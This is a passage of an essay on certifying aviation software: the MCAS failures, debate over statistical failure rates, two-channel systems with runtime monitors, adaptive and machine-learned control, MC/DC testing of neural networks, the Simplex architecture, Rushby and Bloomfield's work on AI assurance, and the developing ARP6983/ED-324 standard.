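The decisive error came in the safety analysis, before DO-178B applies. Level A would have added nine objectives, but none of them addresses whether MCAS should push the nose down on the reading of one sensor, and tests with full MC/DC coverage would have confirmed that MCAS met its requirements. Classifying the failure as catastrophic would have mattered much more, because regulations do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition.

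Rushby's 2011 statement is therefore still true only in a narrow sense. Daniels and Tudor wrote in 2022 that no airliner had been lost in passenger service because DO-178B software failed to implement its requirements correctly. But judged by the standard of perfection, MCAS failed twice in five months. The crashes also weaken one of Rushby's explanations for the good record, which was that experienced integrators catch such problems, because Boeing was an experienced integrator.

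### The dispute over statistics

Daniels and Tudor object to putting failure rates on software. They criticize the use of the Bernoulli process, a model in which every run has the same chance of success, like tosses of one coin. Software often breaks that assumption because it keeps state from one run to the next. A program with a 16-bit counter may work 65,535 times and then fail when the counter returns to zero. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without trouble, and fail on 29 February 2020. Running a million copies for an hour also doesn't show that any copy will run for two hours.

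Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the model's conditions. An analyst has to define what counts as a trial and show that earlier trials do not affect later ones, for instance by resetting the memory each time. If the date affects the result, it is an input, and a test that never includes a leap day justifies no confidence about leap days. This answers the claim that the model is flawed, but not Daniels and Tudor's practical worry that engineers may overlook an input.

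Littlewood and Strigini add in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (2022) that some safety-critical systems do fit the model. Demands on a reactor's protection system may come a year apart, so one is unlikely to influence the next. At the Sizewell B reactor in England, engineers had to show that the software-based primary protection system would fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, and statistical testing eventually showed this with high confidence.

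Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on good development, formal methods and the safety record. They write that nearly 30 years of service have shown DO-178B and its successor to be "sufficient". Littlewood and Strigini's best reply is that this is also a statistical argument, and an incomplete one. To estimate the chance that the next aircraft type will do as well, one would first have to show that most systems really achieved one failure in a billion hours and that following DO-178B was the reason, and Daniels and Tudor show neither.

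Rushby's estimate is weak by the same demand, because the numbers he put into his inequality came from a record that nobody had analysed in this way. The inequality itself is a rule of probability and does not depend on the Bernoulli model. Jones (2022), in another mailing-list thread in *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, thought that the data needed to choose between statistical techniques did not exist, and called the debate "opinions all the way down". That criticism is fair to any figure for DO-178B, though too harsh on cases like Sizewell B.

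### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

Possible perfection is more useful when engineers can design for it. Littlewood and Rushby, inspired by Sizewell B, studied systems with two channels, either of which can bring about a safe state. Sizewell B's primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim perfection. Its hard-wired secondary system is far simpler.

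Suppose that the complex channel, A, fails on a fraction p_A of demands, and that the simple channel, B, has a probability p_B of being imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, Littlewood and Rushby assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about B, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on a particular demand. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

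P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B

This step is not valid for two channels that are merely reliable, because they tend to fail together, as the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

Assessors do not know p_A and p_B exactly, and a misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a term C for common causes. With C at 10⁻⁵, p_A at 10⁻³ and p_B at 10⁻², the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces their product to 10⁻⁸, but the total stays near 10⁻⁵ because of C. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) handles the same uncertainty with the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure of the same for p_B, can be 85% sure that their product is below 10⁻⁸.

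An aircraft cannot shut down in flight, so the second channel becomes a runtime monitor that checks the main system and raises an alarm if a safety property fails. Other systems then ignore the main system's output. If the monitor has one chance in a thousand of being imperfect, it reduces the rate of undetected failures about a thousandfold, except for failures in anything the two systems share, such as sensors. Aviation guidelines already suggest that a level C system with a level A monitor can be used where level A is required.

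False alarms are harder to control. The monitor can raise one while the main system is working normally, so the main system's reliability doesn't protect against them. If the alarm only alerts the crew, a false one does modest harm. Littlewood and Rushby therefore thought a monitor would have suited the A340, provided it checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier than a low-level warning. If the alarm triggers an automatic action that could itself be dangerous, they suggest that the chance of a fault causing false alarms may have to be as low as one in a million. Testing the monitor could relax that requirement to about one in a thousand.

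Even a perfect monitor can do harm if it checks the wrong thing. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor was checking one of the aircraft's data connections for faults, and its designers had assumed that any roll reading above 40 degrees per second must be false. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, so the monitor reset the connection, as specified, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank during the recovery.

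## Adaptive and machine-learned software

In January 2008 Rushby began a three-year NASA project on certifying adaptive systems, which change their behaviour while in operation. Supporters hoped these systems could keep an aircraft flying after damage, or recover it from an attitude its normal controls could not handle. No adaptive control system had yet entered civil aviation, partly because people considered such systems unpredictable.

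An ordinary flight controller compares what the aircraft is doing with what the pilot wants and issues commands that reduce the difference. Engineers design it using a mathematical model of the aircraft, then show that it stays stable even if dents, dirt or an uneven load make the model slightly wrong. An adaptive controller adds a mechanism that adjusts the ordinary controller when the aircraft stops behaving like the model. Rushby explains in his slides *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, apparently from 2011, that this mechanism usually involves some machine learning. It may be a neural network, a program that combines its inputs using many numbers, called weights, that come from training rather than from a programmer.

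### What the evidence takes for granted

Rushby's case about adaptive systems builds on his claim that the evidence listed in DO-178B supports safety only through an unstated argument, which depends on several assumptions about the software.

One assumption of DO-178B is that the requirements are complete. It expects developers to specify in full what the software should do and to verify the code against that specification. The requirements for a fully adaptive system deliberately leave some behaviour open, because the system will learn it in flight. Rushby therefore saw "no clear means of complying" with the guidelines.

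The argument also depends on behaviour being fixed at certification. An authority examines a finished configuration and expects the same one to fly. Rushby regarded adaptive systems as the extreme case of a wider trend towards settling the configuration late. In some aircraft many functions share computers, and the file that sets up the sharing can run to 50,000 lines. A mistake in that file could make many functions fail together. Such mistakes are hard to find by testing because there are many possible configurations and a particular system may configure itself only once.

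Finally, the argument assumes that the new system resembles earlier ones, since the committee relied on experience with those systems when it chose what evidence to require. This is the weakest of the three assumptions. Airliners moved from cable to computer flight controls without ruining their safety record, so a standard can still work when the technology changes somewhat. But a reviewer needs the argument to determine which changes matter.

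In slides for the conference talk *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, Rushby (2008) wrote that it was "not productive" to view a neural network as merely another means of implementing software and then try to apply DO-178B to it. Developers could still write complete requirements for the learning rule, show that the code follows the rule exactly, and collect evidence for every objective. But that evidence would not cover what the system might learn, and a reviewer who checked only for compliance would have no reason to ask about it.

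### Networks that stop learning before use

Many learned components do not adapt in flight. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report that aviation is adopting machine learning for perception in poor visibility and for predicting the best flight path. Developers can train a network for such a task on the ground, freeze its weights and install it like any other program. Rushby's papers of 2007 to 2009 concern systems that change at runtime, so extending his argument to frozen networks is an inference, and only part of the argument carries over.

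The assumption of fixed behaviour holds, so the authority can examine the exact network that will fly, and testers can repeat a test and expect the same result.

The assumption of complete requirements still fails. Developers can require a network to find the runway in a camera image, but they cannot specify which arrangements of pixels amount to a runway. If they could, they might not need a network. The training images have to supply the missing detail, and nobody can check them for completeness the way they might check a list of requirements. The assumption of likeness also fails, because experience with DO-178B comes from programs in which someone wrote each line for a reason a reviewer could trace.

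The gap in requirements may also be harder to notice in a frozen network than in software that learns in flight, where it is obvious. For a frozen network, developers could write low-level requirements that list every layer and weight. The code would match them perfectly, but this would not be evidence that the network can find a runway.

### MC/DC on a neural network

MC/DC, the test criterion for level A software, shows how this could happen. Rushby did not work through the example below, but it follows from the definition of MC/DC and the purposes he identified.

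Take one layer of a simple network, with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. It calculates each output yⱼ from the inputs xᵢ by the formula

yⱼ = max(0, bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

The program multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The layer contains 10,100 trained numbers, but a straightforward program for it has only three decisions. Two control the loops over outputs and inputs, and the third checks whether the total is negative.

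Each decision has a single condition, so MC/DC requires only that each be true at least once and false at least once during testing. Any run of the program meets this requirement for the loops. One test input also meets it for the third decision if some of the 100 totals are negative and others are not. If they all have the same sign, a second input can cover the missing case. The 100 outputs can be zero or positive in as many as 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, but the tests might exercise only one or two of them.

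MC/DC therefore does not serve its most obvious purpose, which is to ensure thorough testing. Much of the logic that determines what ordinary avionics code does is in its decisions, whereas the network's logic is in its weights, which MC/DC does not measure.

Developers also no longer face pressure to write detailed requirements. Tests of the single requirement to calculate the formula cover all the code, so no coverage gap would prompt anyone to specify how the network should treat a wet runway or a road that looks like a runway.

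Coverage only partly serves its remaining purpose, which is to expose unintended functions. It could still reveal a stray branch that a programmer had left in the code. But if the network had learned to recognise runways by the grass beside them, that unintended function would be in the weights, and coverage would not reveal it because the same three decisions would carry it out.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, offer a way to express how little such evidence is worth. They argue that evidence e should do more than fit a claim c. It should also be less likely if the claim is false. One measure they discuss is

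(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. A result near zero means that the evidence is weak. Let c be the claim that the network finds runways reliably, and let e be full MC/DC from tests of the formula. A network with random weights could produce the same evidence, so the two probabilities are nearly equal and the measure is close to zero. Tests on real runway images would be worth more, but MC/DC would let the developers stop after one or two.

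### Hazards instead of correctness

Rushby proposed treating the learning component as a system in its own right instead of asking whether it is correct. Developers would work out what specific harm it could do and show in a safety case how the design prevents that harm. He thought this fitted existing practice, since DO-178B is not mandatory.

In adaptive control, a conventional controller and a learning mechanism share the job of flying the aircraft, and one hazard is that they "could get in each other's way". Rushby attributed the crash of an X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, and the death of its pilot to adaptive control. He outlined how developers could argue that a system avoids this hazard. If the learning mechanism's adjustments stay small, the conventional controller keeps the aircraft stable, and if the conventional controller behaves well, the adjustments stay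 small. The developers would have to prove both claims, but they would not have to define the learning mechanism's correct output. Rushby's colleague Ashish Tiwari had used a machine-checked proof to verify properties of one type of adaptive controller.

Because some behaviour emerges only in flight, Rushby also proposed doing part of the assurance then, using runtime monitors. He expected little from monitoring the software's own requirements, because code developed under DO-178B generally meets them even when they are wrong. He preferred to monitor the assumptions in the safety case, such as limits on how many sensors can be faulty at once.

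Some assumptions are impossible to check in flight. In the Boeing 777 upset near Perth in 2005, a unit that supplied motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure allowed for only one. A monitor could not simply have counted the faulty sensors, because it is often impossible to tell which components have failed.

For such cases, Rushby suggested recording how the software behaves during testing and raising an alarm when it departs from that pattern. The pattern might include the paths the program takes through its code. For a neural network, this method has the same problem as MC/DC, because the program takes nearly the same path whatever the input. A monitor would have to check the network's inputs and outputs, and someone would have to decide which values are abnormal.

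### Switching to adaptive control

Rushby thought it would be especially hard to certify a passenger aircraft that used adaptive controls all the time. In 2009 he expected designers to keep conventional controls for normal flight and switch to adaptive ones only when the conventional ones were inadequate. A certification authority might then relax its demands on the adaptive software, since the aircraft might otherwise be lost, but would worry a great deal about the switch.

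Rushby cited American Airlines Flight 903 as a warning, because a monitor on the aircraft classified a real roll as a sensor error. If a similar monitor had controlled a switch to adaptive mode, it could have given unproven software control of the aircraft while the pilots were recovering from a stall. Such mistakes are hard to rule out because a real emergency and a broken sensor can both produce extreme readings.

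Rushby proposed deriving the monitor from the safety case. A sound case lists every assumption that the conventional controls depend on, so the monitor could switch modes only when one of them had failed. Reviewers can also challenge assumptions that are written down. A reviewer who read that no real roll exceeds 40 degrees per second might have asked whether this holds during an upset. But if reviewers accept a false assumption, the monitor will enforce it, and Rushby acknowledged that the approach needs unusually high confidence in the safety case.

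In the later slides he was more pessimistic. He called an automatic switch "impossible to certify in my view" and said pilots would never use a manual one. He also thought it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage. For example, a wing might lose any part of a control surface, and that part might come off cleanly or be left flapping.

Rushby now preferred the Simplex architecture, designed by the computer scientist Lui Sha. In this design, an untrusted controller flies the aircraft within limits that a simpler, certified controller can handle. A monitor tracks a mathematical measure of how close the aircraft is to instability, and the certified controller takes over if the aircraft gets too close. Rushby compared this measure to a guardrail.

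Simplex switches in the opposite direction from the 2009 design. A false alarm in the 2009 design switches control from the trusted software to the untrusted software, whereas a false alarm in Simplex switches control to the trusted software and probably makes the flight less efficient. This removes much of the danger that Flight 903 illustrated, although the monitor still has to act in time when the untrusted controller goes wrong.

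Simplex also suits a more ordinary use of adaptive control. Aircraft often need as many as 30 sets of control parameters for different speeds, altitudes and weights, and developers have to certify each set. With an adaptive controller providing fine control, the certified controllers "merely need to be safe, not good", so fewer sets might be enough.

Simplex does not help a badly damaged aircraft, which may be outside the limits that the certified controller can handle. Removing the guardrail in a desperate situation would bring back the problem of when to switch. Rushby had also come to doubt that helping damaged aircraft was a good reason for adaptive control. Its supporters often cited the DC-10 that lost its hydraulics and crashed at Sioux City, but he thought the better solution was a better aircraft. *Certification Opportunities for IMA*, his 2008 slides, had already described the awkwardness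 of taking "a pretty safe airplane" and adding complex code that seldom runs.

### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

Rushby returned to machine learning in several papers with Robin Bloomfield, a specialist in safety cases at City St George's, University of London. In their 2020 paper, they admitted that assurance cases had also been "floundering" when applied to autonomous systems driven by machine learning, which suggests that writing out the argument is not enough.

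Bloomfield and Rushby responded by asking that each conclusion in an assurance case follow necessarily from the claims beneath it. In ordinary assurance cases, the evidence for a step often makes the conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Under their approach, developers who argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with each hazard on a list also need evidence that the list is complete. Reviewers then search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong, and the developers have to answer them or openly accept them as remaining risks. For a learned component, this would expose the gaps in the argument but would not supply the missing knowledge of how the network works.

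Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, locate those gaps. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps:

1. Describe the environment.
2. State what the system should do.
3. Analyse the hazards.
4. Set safety requirements.
5. Check that these requirements deal with the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Verify that the specification and the finished system satisfy the safety requirements.
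8. Build the overall assurance case.

Machine learning makes steps 6 and 7 difficult, because developers do not know in detail how a trained network works. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, also make steps 1 to 5 difficult, because their developers do not know where people will use them.

Bloomfield and Rushby trace modern aircraft accidents to step 5 and none to step 7, which fits the record of bad requirements. So verification has been one of aviation's strengths. Machine learning weakens verification and does not improve requirements, so experience with ordinary flight software is a poor guide to how safe a learned component will be.

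Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish what developers measure from what they want to know. In their example, "we performed MC/DC testing and discovered no errors" is a measurement, while "we have no unreachable code" is a useful claim. Inferring the claim from the measurement requires a theory of what the tests can reveal. They find no adequate theory for the usual evaluations of AI, such as random testing and red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour), and conclude that these methods "deliver very low confidence".

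In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge engineers to pursue the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI" by building safety outside the learned component. Engineers would treat that component as an untrusted black box, have a guard check it while it runs, and arrange several layers of defence so that no single failure causes an accident. Simplex is one such design.

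A runtime monitor works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it. If a network proposes a flight path, a monitor written in conventional code could compare the path with a terrain map and the aircraft's limits. That monitor might be simple enough for assessors to argue that it is possibly perfect.

Perception is harder to guard, because a program that checks whether a network has found the runway must find the runway too or rely on a separate source such as radio navigation. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that nobody can assure the accuracy of a picture of the world built by learned perception. In the 2025 paper, they accept that the guard may itself need machine learning, provided it is sufficiently different from the component it checks. But nobody could then make a strong claim that the guard is perfect. The assurance case would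 depend on two imperfect networks failing on different images, and they warn against assuming that such failures are independent.

The 2025 paper also calls aligning opaque AI systems, or training them to behave as people want, an "intractable problem". This is a strong claim for a two-page position paper, and the authors support it mainly by pointing to the large number of individually rare defects that training would have to remove. Their own approach is difficult to apply to general-purpose assistants because a guard needs something definite to check, and they concede that correct answers are hard to specify for many of the tasks people give these systems.

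### A new standard for learned components

Aviation's standards bodies have agreed with part of Rushby's critique. In 2019 two of them, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on AI with members from companies, authorities and a university. Its first publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), examined "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, it concluded that safety-critical AI would need new means of compliance.

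This is some evidence against the fear that authorities would approve a neural network under the old guidelines without proper scrutiny. Experts noticed that the guidelines did not fit neural networks, even though DO-178C does not state its argument. But it took a dedicated committee to set out the problem, and a reviewer working alone on one application might not do as well.

The committee's main project is a document, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, on developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between 1 August and mid-September 2025. In slides from that September, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's page for the committee had listed 31 December 2026. Even the earlier date would come seven years after the committee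 began.

The consultation described the draft as a "Process Standard", the kind of document that Rushby criticised for listing evidence without an argument. A process standard can still include its reasons, and this committee has published its analysis of the old standards before issuing the new one. But explaining why the old evidence is inadequate does not show that the new evidence will be enough. The standard would also have to connect each item it requires, such as a check on the training data, to a claim about safety.

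There is still a good case for writing a standard, because without one each applicant has to invent a way to justify a learned component, and each authority has to judge an unfamiliar argument with little to compare it to. A standard can set a minimum that inexperienced companies must meet and spread lessons from the first projects. Rushby valued standards for this reason, but there is little experience yet with learned components in safety-critical roles. A committee writing a standard now therefore has to rely more on reasoning about why the evidence it requires should be enough, which makes it more important to publish that reasoning with the list of required evidence.
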